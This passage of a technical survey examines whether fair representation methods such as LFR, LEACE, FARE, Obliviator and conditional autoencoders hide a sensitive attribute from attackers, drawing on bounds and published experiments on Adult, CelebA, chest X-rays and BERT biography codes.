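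Adversarial training reduced leakage in all four of Elazar and Goldberg's tests, but they advise against trusting the adversary's own score and recommend training a separate attacker, preferably on unseen data. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) acknowledges the same weakness in its own method and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. However many attackers an auditor trains, their success gives only a lower limit on what the best attacker could do. McNamara and colleagues add that a recipient who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to test the code with a weak learner, because a weak learner makes the code look fair.

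### An upper bound on mutual information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, explain the problem in terms of mutual information. Let H(S) be the uncertainty about S before anyone sees the code u, and let ℓ be an adversary's average logarithmic loss, both in bits. Then

I(u; S) ≥ H(S) − ℓ

The two sides are equal only for the best adversary. An encoder that raises a weaker adversary's loss lowers the right-hand side but may not reduce the information itself. In the 0-or-1 example, logistic regression has a loss of one bit, so the right-hand side is zero, even though the code contains one bit of information about S.

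They therefore derive a limit from the other side. It starts from an identity involving the record x:

I(u; S) = I(u; x) − I(u; x | S) + I(u; S | x)

The last term is zero if the encoder computes the code from the record alone. (This is the term that Botros and Tomczak penalised.) The middle term is what the code reveals about the record to someone who already knows S. It equals H(x | S), the uncertainty about the record given S, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the code. That remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the average loss of a decoder that rebuilds x from u and S, so

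I(u; S) ≤ I(u; x) − H(x | S) + reconstruction loss given S

Because H(x | S) depends only on the data, training can reduce the limit by making the code carry less information about the record while keeping reconstruction good. Dropping information about S harms reconstruction least, since the decoder receives S anyway.

Moyer and colleagues' limit does not cover LFR, because it assumes that the encoder ignores S. In the earlier example, where both groups have the same records and only the feature weights differ, the code reveals one bit about the record whether or not one knows S. The first two terms of the identity therefore cancel, and the whole leak comes from the third term, which Moyer and colleagues set to zero. Their limit is also hard to evaluate, because H(x | S) is unknown and they estimate I(u; x) by comparing pairs of people in each batch. The method can therefore serve as a training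 penalty, but it does not guarantee a limit on how much the finished code leaks.

On Adult, attackers predicted gender from the researchers' codes with 77.6% accuracy, about 11 points lower than from the codes of VFAE or an adversarial method, and the codes predicted income as accurately as VFAE's. The penalty therefore reduced leakage considerably, but the attacker still beat the constant guess by 10 points. The researchers could reproduce the low leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported for VFAE only when they used logistic regression as the attacker.

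Even a reliable limit on mutual information must be very small to be useful. McNamara and colleagues bound the acceptance gap using the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing the code. For groups of equal size, their bound allows a gap of up to 37 percentage points when the code carries 0.1 bits of information about S, and up to 12 points when it carries 0.01 bits.

### Encoders whose densities can be calculated

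For an ordinary neural network encoder, nobody can calculate the likelihoods that the best attacker's rule compares, because many records may lead to the same code. Balunović and colleagues avoid this by using normalizing flows, which are invertible functions built from simple steps. If f is the flow for one group and p is the density of that group's records, the density of its codes is

p(f⁻¹(u)) × |det ∂f⁻¹/∂u|

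The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, one flow can leave the narrow group unchanged while the other divides the wide group's values by 1.2. The wide group's codes then have density 1.2 × p(1.2u) at u. This is the standard normal density, so the groups match exactly.

Training adjusts both flows to make the code densities similar while keeping Y predictable. The data holder can then apply the best attacker's rule directly to estimate d, which gives an upper bound of (1 + d)/2 on every attacker's balanced accuracy.

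For categorical data, Balunović and colleagues solve the matching problem exactly. Suppose three types of record have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in group B. Their method gives the most common type in each group the same code, then does the same for the second and third most common, so the two groups have identical code distributions. This may give the same code to records with different labels, so the method also matches types within each predicted label, and chooses at random between the two matchings to trade accuracy against fairness.

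On Adult, this approach capped every attacker at 61.1%, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.4%, compared with 86.1% for LAFTR, but the stronger attacker reached 84.6% on LAFTR's codes.

Calculating the cap requires knowing the density of the original records in each group. If each estimated density is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the truth, the true d may be up to 0.1 larger than calculated, which would raise the cap from 61.1% to 66.1%. Usually nobody can calculate how good the estimates are. Balunović and colleagues dropped uninformative features to make estimation easier, and they suggest that regulators set rules for how companies estimate densities. Their attackers stayed close to or below the caps, which is encouraging, but this is again evidence only about the attackers they tested.

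### Codes with finitely many values

Two of the same researchers later removed the need for density estimates. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) restrict the encoder to a fixed list of k possible codes, so counting people is enough to estimate how the groups differ. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same code. The tree's splits are chosen to separate people by Y while keeping the mix of groups in each cell as even as possible.

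With groups of equal size, the best attacker guesses the larger group in each cell. If half the population is in a cell that is 60% group A and the other half is in a cell that is 40% group A, that attacker is right 60% of the time. If the groups differ in size, the calculation first reweights people so that each group counts equally.

The observed shares may differ from the true ones, so Jovanović and colleagues add three allowances for sampling error:

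- Confidence limits on the groups' overall proportions, from the training data.
- A confidence limit on the best attacker's success within each cell, from people whom they didn't use to train the tree. These limits hold for all cells at once.
- A limit on the error in the cells' relative sizes, from a third set of people.

The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for every classifier that uses only the code. It requires the people in the samples to be drawn independently from the population in which recipients will use the code, but requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

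For one encoder on the Health data, a neural network predicted the task label with 79.3% accuracy and an acceptance gap of 26.2 points. The certificate limited the gap to 39.1 points for any classifier, so no attacker could predict the sensitive attribute with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. All 24 other classifiers trained on the codes stayed below the certified gap, including the 12 trained to be as unfair as possible.

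A certificate's worst-case guarantee can be weak. When Jovanović and colleagues reused their Health codes for a different medical prediction, a classifier had a gap of at most 5 points, but the certificate for its code allowed 57. Merging people into cells also loses information. The best accuracy fell by up to 1.5 points in their main experiments, and their method often lost more accuracy than others in the reuse tests that permitted a larger gap.

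### Releasing the sampled cluster instead of the soft assignment

LFR already produces a code with finitely many values, the sampled cluster Z. Jovanović and colleagues exclude LFR from their definition because its mapping is probabilistic. But their certificate requires only independent pairs, each consisting of a code and a value of S, so it would also work for Z if the data holder drew one cluster for each person and released nothing else.

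LFR's fairness term is twice the total variation distance for Z, so with groups of equal size,

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σₖ | average of Mₖ in group A − average of Mₖ in group B |

Suppose there are ten clusters and no average differs between the groups by more than 0.0027, the largest difference that Zemel and colleagues found on the Adult dataset. The differences then sum to at most 0.027, so no attacker can exceed 50.7% accuracy, and a recipient's acceptance gap is at most 1.35 percentage points. With fifty clusters, the same maximum difference would allow an attacker up to 53.4% accuracy.

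These figures ignore sampling error, which is easy to include because there are few possible attackers. An attacker who sees one of ten labels chooses whether to guess A or B for each label, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. Two of them ignore the label. If the data holder estimates the averages from 5,000 new people in each group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for the other 1,022 rules at once. With 95% confidence, the observed d is at most 0.045 too low, so the limit on accuracy rises from 50.7% to 52.9%. The rules available to attackers who see M can't be listed in this way, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the possible values of M.

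In the 0-or-1 example, releasing Z instead of M reduces the best attacker's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Releasing Z doesn't require retraining LFR, but it has several drawbacks.

Replacing each record with a sampled cluster label loses detail about each person. A label from ten clusters can carry at most 3.3 bits, and a recipient's model can produce at most ten different scores from it. In the four-person example, once the prototypes have moved, rebuilding each record from its sampled prototype instead of a blend raises the expected reconstruction term from 1.00 to 1.66.

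The draw also adds chance to decisions. Person C in that example has M₁ = 0.599, and the prediction weights 0.2 and 0.9 give a score of 0.48. If the vendor sees only Z, C has a 60% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, C would be rejected using M but has a 40% chance of being accepted using Z. Across the four people, the draw changes one decision on average. Two people with identical records can receive different decisions, which conflicts with the principle of treating similar people similarly.

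The randomness in Z also equalises acceptance rates. In the lender example, the lender accepted all of group A and half of group B when it used M with a cut-off of 0.5. With Z, it accepts half of each group, but a coin toss decides which members of group A it accepts, since they all had M₁ = 0.5.

The data holder must also draw Z only once per person and reuse the result. Suppose that, in the 0-or-1 example, it makes a new draw for each vendor and two vendors compare their labels. The two labels always match for members of group A, but match only half the time for members of group B. Guessing A when the labels match and B when they differ is right 75% of the time. With five draws, guessing A only when all the labels match is right 97% of the time, because repeated draws gradually reveal M.

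Assigning each person to their most probable cluster would avoid the randomness, but LFR's penalty doesn't limit how much those assignments leak. Suppose M₁ is 0.51 for everyone in group B and still 0 or 1, in equal proportions, in group A. The averages differ by only 0.01, but all of group B and half of group A would go to cluster 1, so an attacker could reach 75% accuracy. A data holder who wants fixed labels therefore has to measure the groups' shares in each cluster after assignment, as FARE does with its cells.

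## Whether the remaining information can be recovered in practice

Most of the example codes so far were built to make a point, and a data holder could reasonably doubt that a trained encoder would produce anything like them. People who are satisfied with equal averages and people who want more therefore disagree first about the facts, specifically how well an attacker can predict S from a real code whose group averages match.

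### The 2015 comparison of LFR and VFAE

Louizos and colleagues ran an early experiment on this question in the paper where they objected to LFR's penalty. They trained LFR, with 50 units, and VFAE on the Adult, German and Health data, using the same training and test sets as Zemel and colleagues. To predict S from each code, they trained a linear probe (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a random forest). They also measured discrimination, the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions.

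On Adult, LFR did best on the usual measures, predicting Y most accurately and discriminating least, but a random forest could still predict S from its code. An audit of the decisions alone would not have revealed this. On Health, logistic regression could not predict S better than chance from either method's code, but a random forest could. On German, the probes could not predict S from either code, although LFR discriminated more than VFAE. Because a decision computed from a code can serve as a guess at S, either the probes failed to detect some information about S or the difference in discrimination arose by chance in a dataset of only 1,000 people.

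The Adult and Health results are what one would expect if LFR matched the averages and left other differences in place. But the experiment does not isolate higher moments as the cause, because LFR and VFAE differ in more than their penalties. For example, VFAE draws each code at random, and Louizos and colleagues kept this randomness when making predictions because they found that it helped to hide S. They did not report how closely LFR's group averages matched, and a random forest can also exploit small gaps in the averages. On Health, the random forest beat chance on VFAE's code too, even though VFAE penalises differences in every moment.

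### Photographs of faces after LEACE

A cleaner test is to equalise the group averages of existing codes while changing as little else as possible, as LEACE does. He et al. ran this test in November 2026 on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling, young or wearing lipstick. Four general-purpose image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) turned each photograph into a code with 768 units. The researchers tested 85 pairs of labels, with one label as S and the other as Y. LEACE does not use Y, so the 85 pairs test it on at most 34 different attributes to hide.

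They used a fifth of the people to explore the data and form hypotheses, and reserved the other 8,142 for the main experiment. They divided these people into five parts and used each part once as the test set. Of the people in the other four parts, 80% went to the data holder, who fitted LEACE, and 20% to the attacker. Each side set aside a tenth of its people as validation data. This left roughly 93,000 photographs for the data holder to train on and roughly 23,000 for the attacker, who knew S for each of them. All photographs of a person stayed on the same side of every split, so an attacker could not succeed by recognising a face from its training data.

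| Model predicting S | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The data holder's photographs | The same photographs | 0.500 |
| Linear attacker | The attacker's photographs | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural-network attacker | The attacker's photographs | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges cover the four encoders, with each encoder's score averaged over the 85 pairs.

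As explained earlier, the 0.500 only checks the algebra.

On new people, the averages are no longer exactly equal. A rough formula from He and colleagues gives the AUROC that a linear attacker who knew the true averages could reach through sampling error alone. With 93,000 independent photographs, this AUROC is about 0.55 for an attribute that half the people have and 0.58 for one that a tenth have. Sampling error is therefore large enough to explain the linear attacker's success.

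It cannot explain the neural network's success, because the researchers trained the network and the linear attacker on the same photographs and gave both the same test. The network was not unusually powerful either. It had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units, and the researchers did not tune its settings to each attribute.

One can convert these scores into the accuracy figures used earlier. If the total variation distance between the groups' codes is d, no score can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2, because no score can beat chance on the part the two distributions share. An AUROC of a therefore implies that d is at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)). An AUROC of 0.863 guarantees that the best attacker's balanced accuracy is at least 74%, and 0.903 guarantees at least 78%. The linear attacker's 0.554 guarantees only 53%.

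Real codes with matched averages can therefore leak a great deal. How much a code would leak after training with a mean penalty is less certain, because nobody trained these four encoders to hide anything. An encoder that keeps only what helps to predict Y might carry less information about S, or it might move that information out of the averages. The CelebA labels are also stand-ins for sensitive attributes. Most of them describe something visible in the photograph, which a good image encoder is likely to record in many ways.

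### Chest tubes in hospital X-rays

He and colleagues also tested a truly sensitive attribute, with an attacker who had far fewer examples. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, of which 1,423 show a chest tube. The codes came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The splits were like those for CelebA, but made by patient, and left the attacker only about 200 X-rays with a tube to learn from.

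The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data. Without knowing the diagnosis, this attacker detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.934 from the original codes and 0.804 after LEACE. A linear probe tested on the fitting data again scored exactly 0.5, so an auditor who relied on that check would have approved the release.

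Only part of the 0.804 comes from differences beyond the averages. Because tubes are rare, LEACE estimates the tube group's average imprecisely. By the same rough formula, this sampling error alone could allow a linear attacker an AUROC of up to 0.76. But when the researchers fitted LEACE on the same codes they then attacked, which removes most of this error, a neural network could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The collapsed lung itself also contributes to the signal. It appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube, so an attacker can partly predict which X-rays have one by detecting the disease that the codes are supposed to reveal.

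### Re-tests of eight published methods

LEACE edits codes after training. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) re-tested eight methods that instead try to hide S during training, including LFR and VFAE. They ran each method on six datasets, with 15 random training/test splits and 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. To try to recover S from the codes, they used an automated machine-learning tool that searches through many kinds of classifier and their settings. They chose two of the datasets, on incomes in Alaska and Hawaii with race as S, to be hard cases, because the tool predicted race from the original records much better than linear models did.

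The attacker's success approached chance as the fairness weight increased for VFAE and the other methods that draw codes at random or round them to a few values. It stayed well above chance at many or all weights for LFR and the other methods that produce continuous codes without randomness. Cerrato and colleagues note that LFR's mapping appears to be random in the original paper, but that the AIF360 implementation they used returned the same continuous code every time. Their attacker therefore saw the soft assignment M, so the result is not evidence against releasing a single sampled cluster Z.

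It also doesn't show that LFR leaked because its penalty covers only averages, since other methods leaked too. One penalises MMD, as VFAE does, but lacks VFAE's randomness, and another trains against an adversary.

Cerrato and colleagues offer a more general explanation. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the code determines the record it came from, so it contains exactly as much information about S as the record does. They present this argument as an impossibility theorem for networks that have one-to-one activation functions and no random noise or rounding, because either would break the link between code and record.

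The theorem is narrower than that, because a layer's weights can also merge records. A layer that gives a feature zero weight produces the same output for any two records that differ only in that feature. In the small LEACE example, a fixed linear edit turned four codes into two and removed all information about S. The researchers also acknowledge that S can become harder to detect as the groups' codes move closer together, even if no information is lost. The argument is a reason to suspect continuous codes, but the experiments provide the evidence that attackers can exploit them.

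The design may have disadvantaged some methods. Cerrato and colleagues set the fairness weight to zero, chose each method's other settings to predict Y as well as possible, and then kept those settings as they raised the weight. Different settings might have hidden S better.

As in 2015, fair decisions did not reliably indicate what a code contained. The adversarial method produced fair decisions on criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, but its codes still revealed S. The researchers suggest that this can happen when S and Y are correlated, because a classifier that predicts Y badly will also treat the groups more alike.

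### Decisions trained under a constraint on average scores

A classifier's score is in effect a code with one unit, so it is the simplest case for checking what equal averages achieve. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) proposed training classifiers with a limit on the covariance between S and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. If that distance is the score, the constraint limits the gap between the groups' average scores.

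Lohaus and colleagues explained why such constraints can fail and measured how often they do. On each of six datasets, they trained a linear classifier and a more flexible one that can draw curved boundaries. The constraint allowed no gap between the groups' average scores on the training data. The table gives results on new data for four of the datasets. Scores have no fixed range, so gaps in average score are comparable only within a row.

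| Dataset | Classifier | Gap in average score, without → with constraint | Gap in positive decisions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 |
| CelebA | Flexible | 0.46 → 0.02 | 20 → 17 |
| Adult | Linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 25 → 0 |
| Adult | Flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 |
| Dutch census | Linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 |
| Dutch census | Flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 |
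| Communities and Crime | Linear | 3.25 → 0.09 | 65 → 15 |
| Communities and Crime | Flexible | 2.64 → 0.22 | 67 → 45 |

On CelebA, where the task was to recognise a smile and S was the person's sex, the linear classifier's gap in average score almost disappeared, but its gap in decisions fell by only 4 points, to 21. Someone who sees only the decisions can therefore guess a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 60.5%. On Communities and Crime, the task was to predict whether an American community has a high rate of violent crime, and S was whether the community has an above-average share of white residents. Someone who sees only the flexible classifier's decisions can guess S there with a balanced accuracy of 72.5%.

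The constraint worked much better with linear classifiers on the Dutch census and on Communities and Crime. Its perfect result on Adult means little, because the classifier gave almost everyone the same decision and its error rate rose from 19% to 24%.

Equal decisions do not require equal average scores either. *Fairness Constraints* states that if the groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, the covariance will be close to zero in a large enough training set. But Lohaus and colleagues also tested their own method, which adjusts the strength of a fairness penalty until the decision rates match. With a linear classifier on CelebA, it reduced the gap in decision rates to 2 points while the average scores stayed 0.42 apart.

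The table shows how the constraint performs when the model's complexity is chosen for accuracy alone. Lohaus and colleagues repeated the tests, this time choosing the complexity that gave the fairest decisions among reasonably accurate classifiers. The constrained classifiers then did much better, and on most datasets they were as fair as the team's own method, though the linear one still failed on CelebA. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the constraint, since simpler models can be fairer even without it.

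### Testing a particular release

These experiments show that a data holder cannot assume matched averages are enough, but they don't measure how much the holder's own code leaks. The best way to measure that is to train new attackers on the code, using data from separate sets of people to fit the encoder or eraser, train the attackers and test them. The attackers should include several nonlinear kinds, such as neural networks and random forests, because each kind finds some patterns more easily than others.

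Researchers still use linear probes to test for leakage. Kenfack and colleagues, whose method trains against an adversary, reported that a linear probe predicted S from their codes with an AUROC of 0.542, close to guessing, compared with 0.746 for codes from an ordinary model. In the CelebA tests, however, linear attackers scored about the same on codes from which a neural network obtained 0.863 or more. The 0.542 is therefore weak evidence of how well a recipient could predict S with a nonlinear model such as XGBoost.

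If an attack scores higher on new people than chance would produce, that proves the code leaks. An auditor can estimate the scores chance would produce by shuffling S among the attacker's training examples and repeating the attack, as He and colleagues did for one of their tests.

A failed attack does not prove that the attribute has been removed. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". They prove that their own method hides S from every attacker if the code is independent of S in the whole population, but acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve this independence. So they too rely on nonlinear probes and on tests of dependence with held-out data.

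An attack can miss a leak completely, as an extension of the three-unit code shows. Suppose a code has 50 units, each +1 or −1, and the product of 25 particular units is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The code is otherwise random. Any 24 units then have the same joint distribution in both groups, so a decision tree that checks at most 24 units before each prediction cannot beat guessing, no matter how many examples it learns from. Someone who knows which 25 units to multiply can always identify the group. An encoder is unlikely to learn this code by accident, but the failed attack would not rule it out.

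An auditor can miss a leak that affects few people, even with a well-chosen attacker. Suppose a code reveals S with certainty for 1% of people and reveals nothing about the rest. With groups of equal size, the best attacker is right 50.5% of the time. In a test on 2,000 people, an attacker's accuracy typically varies by about 1.1 percentage points by chance, so the auditor would probably not detect the leak, even though the code exposes about 20 of those people.

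The result also applies only to attackers with similar resources. A recipient who knows S for more people can train a better attacker, and one who knows each person's task label may be able to infer S by combining the label with a code that reveals nothing about S on its own.

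## What removing more than the averages costs, and whether independence is the right goal

Codes with matched averages can still leak a lot about S, so a data holder may want to make the whole code independent of S. But if S is associated with the task label Y, independence makes Y harder to predict, and it doesn't hide S from someone who already knows Y. Researchers therefore disagree about how much accuracy to give up for independence, and whether to aim for it at all.

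### The least accuracy that independence can cost

A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a decision satisfies statistical parity, then

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ | base rate in A − base rate in B |

The proof uses the fact that a group's acceptance rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate, because an error is a person whose decision differs from their Y. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate, so each group's error rate is at least the distance from this shared rate to the group's base rate. These two distances add up to at least the gap between the base rates, so the two error rates do too. Any decision that uses only a code independent of S satisfies parity, so the bound applies to every recipient who decides from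 such a code alone.

Suppose 80 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender who knows exactly who would repay, but has to accept half of each group, can do no better than this:

| | Would repay, accepted | Would repay, rejected | Would not repay, accepted | Would not repay, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Women | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Both error rates are 30%, and they add up to the 60-point gap in base rates. If the lender accepted 80% of each group, it would make no errors about men, but its error rate for women would be 60%.

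On the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, and at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these errors because, unlike the bound, it gives the larger group more weight. Men make up 67.3% of the data, so a decision maker with perfect information would maximise overall accuracy by accepting 31% of each group. The overall error rate would then be only 6.4%, but all the errors would be in decisions about women.

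If parity is only approximate, the bound falls by the remaining gap in acceptance rates, which is at most the total variation distance d between the groups' codes. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off by training neural networks on the Adult dataset against an adversary that predicted gender from the last hidden layer.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in acceptance rates |
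|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

With a weight of 5, the network lost less than one point of accuracy and removed most of the gap in acceptance. The bound requires the errors to add up to at least 16.5 points in that case, far below the actual 29.5. Income is hard to predict from census data, so the network already made many errors without a parity requirement, and it could exchange some of them for others with little loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. The bound doesn't explain the added error, which probably comes from the training.

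The gap between the two groups' error rates fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with an adversary weight of 50. Zhao and Gordon prove that a code with the same distribution in both groups gives them similar error rates if the record nearly determines Y and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. They attribute the persistent gap on Adult to failures of these two conditions.

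### Projecting the code onto fewer dimensions

The bound gives the smallest loss that independence requires, and existing methods may cause a much larger one. Several recent methods edit finished codes, as LEACE does, but also try to remove nonlinear signals about S. Researchers often compare them on BERT's codes for biographies, where S is gender and Y is one of 28 professions.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a subspace in which the two groups have the same distribution, and project every code onto it. Their method, LEOPARD, replaces a code u with UUᵀu, where U is a matrix with r orthonormal columns and r is the number of dimensions to keep. Gradient descent adjusts U to reduce the MMD between the groups' projected codes, computed with Gaussian kernels of five widths. A second loss term, ‖UᵀU − I‖², keeps the columns close to orthonormal, and a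 final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. An orthogonal projection can't shrink the dimensions it keeps, so training can't lower the MMD just by making the codes small.

The MMD term alone did not remove strong linear signals well, so the better version of LEOPARD applies a form of LEACE first. Its results on the biographies depend on how many of the 768 dimensions remain:

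| Code | Accuracy in predicting gender | Accuracy in predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing without the code | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Going from 150 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4. A projection can only keep or drop a whole direction, and by this stage the directions that still reveal gender also carry a lot of information about profession.

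### Reshaping the code in small steps

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use neural networks, which can bend the code as well as flatten it. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with HSIC and repeats two steps:

1. Train an encoder whose output has a low HSIC with S and a high HSIC with both the original code and the encoder's current input.
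2. Among smooth nonlinear functions of the output that have zero covariance with S, choose the ones that covary most strongly with the original code and the current input. Their values become the input for the next round.

The supervised form of Obliviator is also designed to preserve dependence on Y in both steps, while the unsupervised form doesn't use Y. Akbari and colleagues repeat the two steps because an encoder trained to do everything at once tends to discard weak signals about Y. Testing the code after each round also shows how much accuracy on Y is lost with each further reduction in leakage.

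The loss of profession accuracy depended on the language model that produced the codes. With codes from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, supervised Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, much smaller than the loss with BERT's codes. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". Their conclusion can apply only to the loss above Zhao and Gordon's bound, which holds for every model. The same proof works for a task with many classes if the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Y replaces the gap in base rates. Men and women in the biographies are distributed differently across professions, so some of the loss is unavoidable.

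The bound also suggests another reading of an experiment in the Obliviator paper, which trained the method on tweets in which 80% of the happy tweets, but only 20% of the sad ones, were in African-American English. The trade-off was worse than on balanced data, and the paper attributes this to a biased estimate of HSIC. But if happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of the others. Any sentiment classifier that uses a code independent of dialect in that sample must then have error rates in the two dialect groups that add up to at least 60 percentage points, even if HSIC is known exactly.

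### Giving the decoder the sensitive attribute

Simai and colleagues use a simpler design, an autoencoder whose decoder receives S as well as the code. If x is BERT's code for a biography, u the new code and x̂ the decoder's reconstruction, training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × HSIC(u, S)

As in VFAE, giving S to the decoder lets the encoder drop S without making reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues scale every code to length 1 before computing HSIC, so the encoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking the codes.

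They justify the reconstruction term with an identity. If u is a function of x and is independent of S, then

I(x; u) = H(x | S) − H(x | u, S)

The left-hand side is the information that u keeps about x. On the right, the first term depends only on the data, and the second is the uncertainty about x that remains given u and S, both of which the decoder has. So if an encoder lets the decoder rebuild x exactly, its code keeps as much information about x as any deterministic code independent of S can. Obliviator uses HSIC to decide what to preserve, but HSIC does not in general have this link to information. For example, rescaling a code changes its HSIC with x but not the information it contains.

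Simai and colleagues compared the methods at the point where a new attacker predicts gender from the edited BERT codes with about 56% accuracy:

| Method | Uses profession labels | Accuracy in predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviator, unsupervised | No | about 56% |
| Obliviator, supervised | Yes | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | No | about 74% |

On DeepSeek's codes, with gender accuracy around 57%, the autoencoder kept 76% profession accuracy and the two forms of Obliviator kept between 50% and 70%, so most of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. If the original BERT codes support about 80% profession accuracy, as Saillenfest and Lemberger measured, hiding gender from these attackers lowered the autoencoder's profession accuracy by about six points. LEACE lowered profession accuracy by two points on the same kind of data, but hid gender only from linear attackers.

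LEOPARD's 65.5% at a similar gender accuracy isn't directly comparable, because Saillenfest and Lemberger used scikit-learn's standard neural networks as attackers, while Simai and colleagues used larger networks with five hidden layers and counted the best of three attempts. LEOPARD had a worse trade-off than the autoencoder in that comparison.

The figures make every method look somewhat better than it is, because Simai and colleagues trained each one five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. An accuracy of 56% is slightly above the 53.7% that comes from always guessing "male". For groups of these sizes, it implies that d is at least about 0.05, so the best attacker has a balanced accuracy of at least 52.5%, but how much higher is unknown.

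### What the autoencoder's guarantee assumes

According to the theorem behind the conditional autoencoder, u contains no information about S and keeps everything else in x. Only the second claim is substantive, because the first is true by definition once u is independent of S. The second claim requires that the decoder rebuild x perfectly, that u be exactly independent of S in the whole population, and that x combine S with other information that is independent of S.

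Training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence, partly because the loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a poor solution. The biographies don't meet the remaining condition, because the "other information" includes a person's profession, which is associated with gender.

Simai and colleagues examined this last problem in a simulation. Each artificial record contained three hidden numbers and an attribute with four possible values, which depended on the first number to an adjustable degree. A neural network could not predict the attribute from u better than chance, however strong the dependence was. The code kept the other two numbers almost perfectly but lost more of the first as the dependence grew. At least in small artificial data, the method therefore degrades gradually, losing the information that conflicts with independence.

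### What a code reveals to someone who knows the task label

In the lending example, the lender's decision is itself a one-unit code, and it is independent of gender because the lender accepts half of each group. But combined with knowledge of who would repay, the decision reveals some applicants' gender, because everyone who would repay and was rejected is a man, and everyone who would not repay and was accepted is a woman.

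He and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever S and Y are associated and the code is both independent of S and useful for predicting Y. Suppose it did not happen, so that among people with the same Y, the code had the same distribution in both groups. Call this distribution f₁ for people with Y = 1 and f₀ for people with Y = 0. If a group's base rate is π, its overall distribution of codes is the mixture πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀. The difference between the groups' distributions is then

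(π_A − π_B) × (f₁ − f₀)

Independence requires this difference to be zero. Because the base rates π_A and π_B differ, f₁ must equal f₀, and the code then carries no information about Y. The same algebra gives the version for averages mentioned in connection with linear attackers.

Independence is no protection against someone who knows Y even when S and Y are unrelated. He and colleagues show this with the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Let Y and S be two fair coin tosses and let the code be their exclusive-or:

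| Y | S | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both groups, half of the people have the code 1, so the code alone gives no information about S. But the code equals S when Y = 0 and 1 − S when Y = 1, so anyone who knows a person's Y can work out S from the code. This is an extreme case, because the code by itself is useless for predicting Y, but data holders often release Y together with the codes.

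He and colleagues separate two ways of learning S. One is to infer it from Y, which doesn't require the latent code. In the chest X-ray data, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others, so the diagnosis already reveals a lot about whether a tube is present. The other is within-label leakage, which is any ability to tell the groups apart among people with the same Y. They argue that a data holder that has authorised recipients to predict Y has already accepted what Y reveals about S, and should prevent only the within-label leakage.

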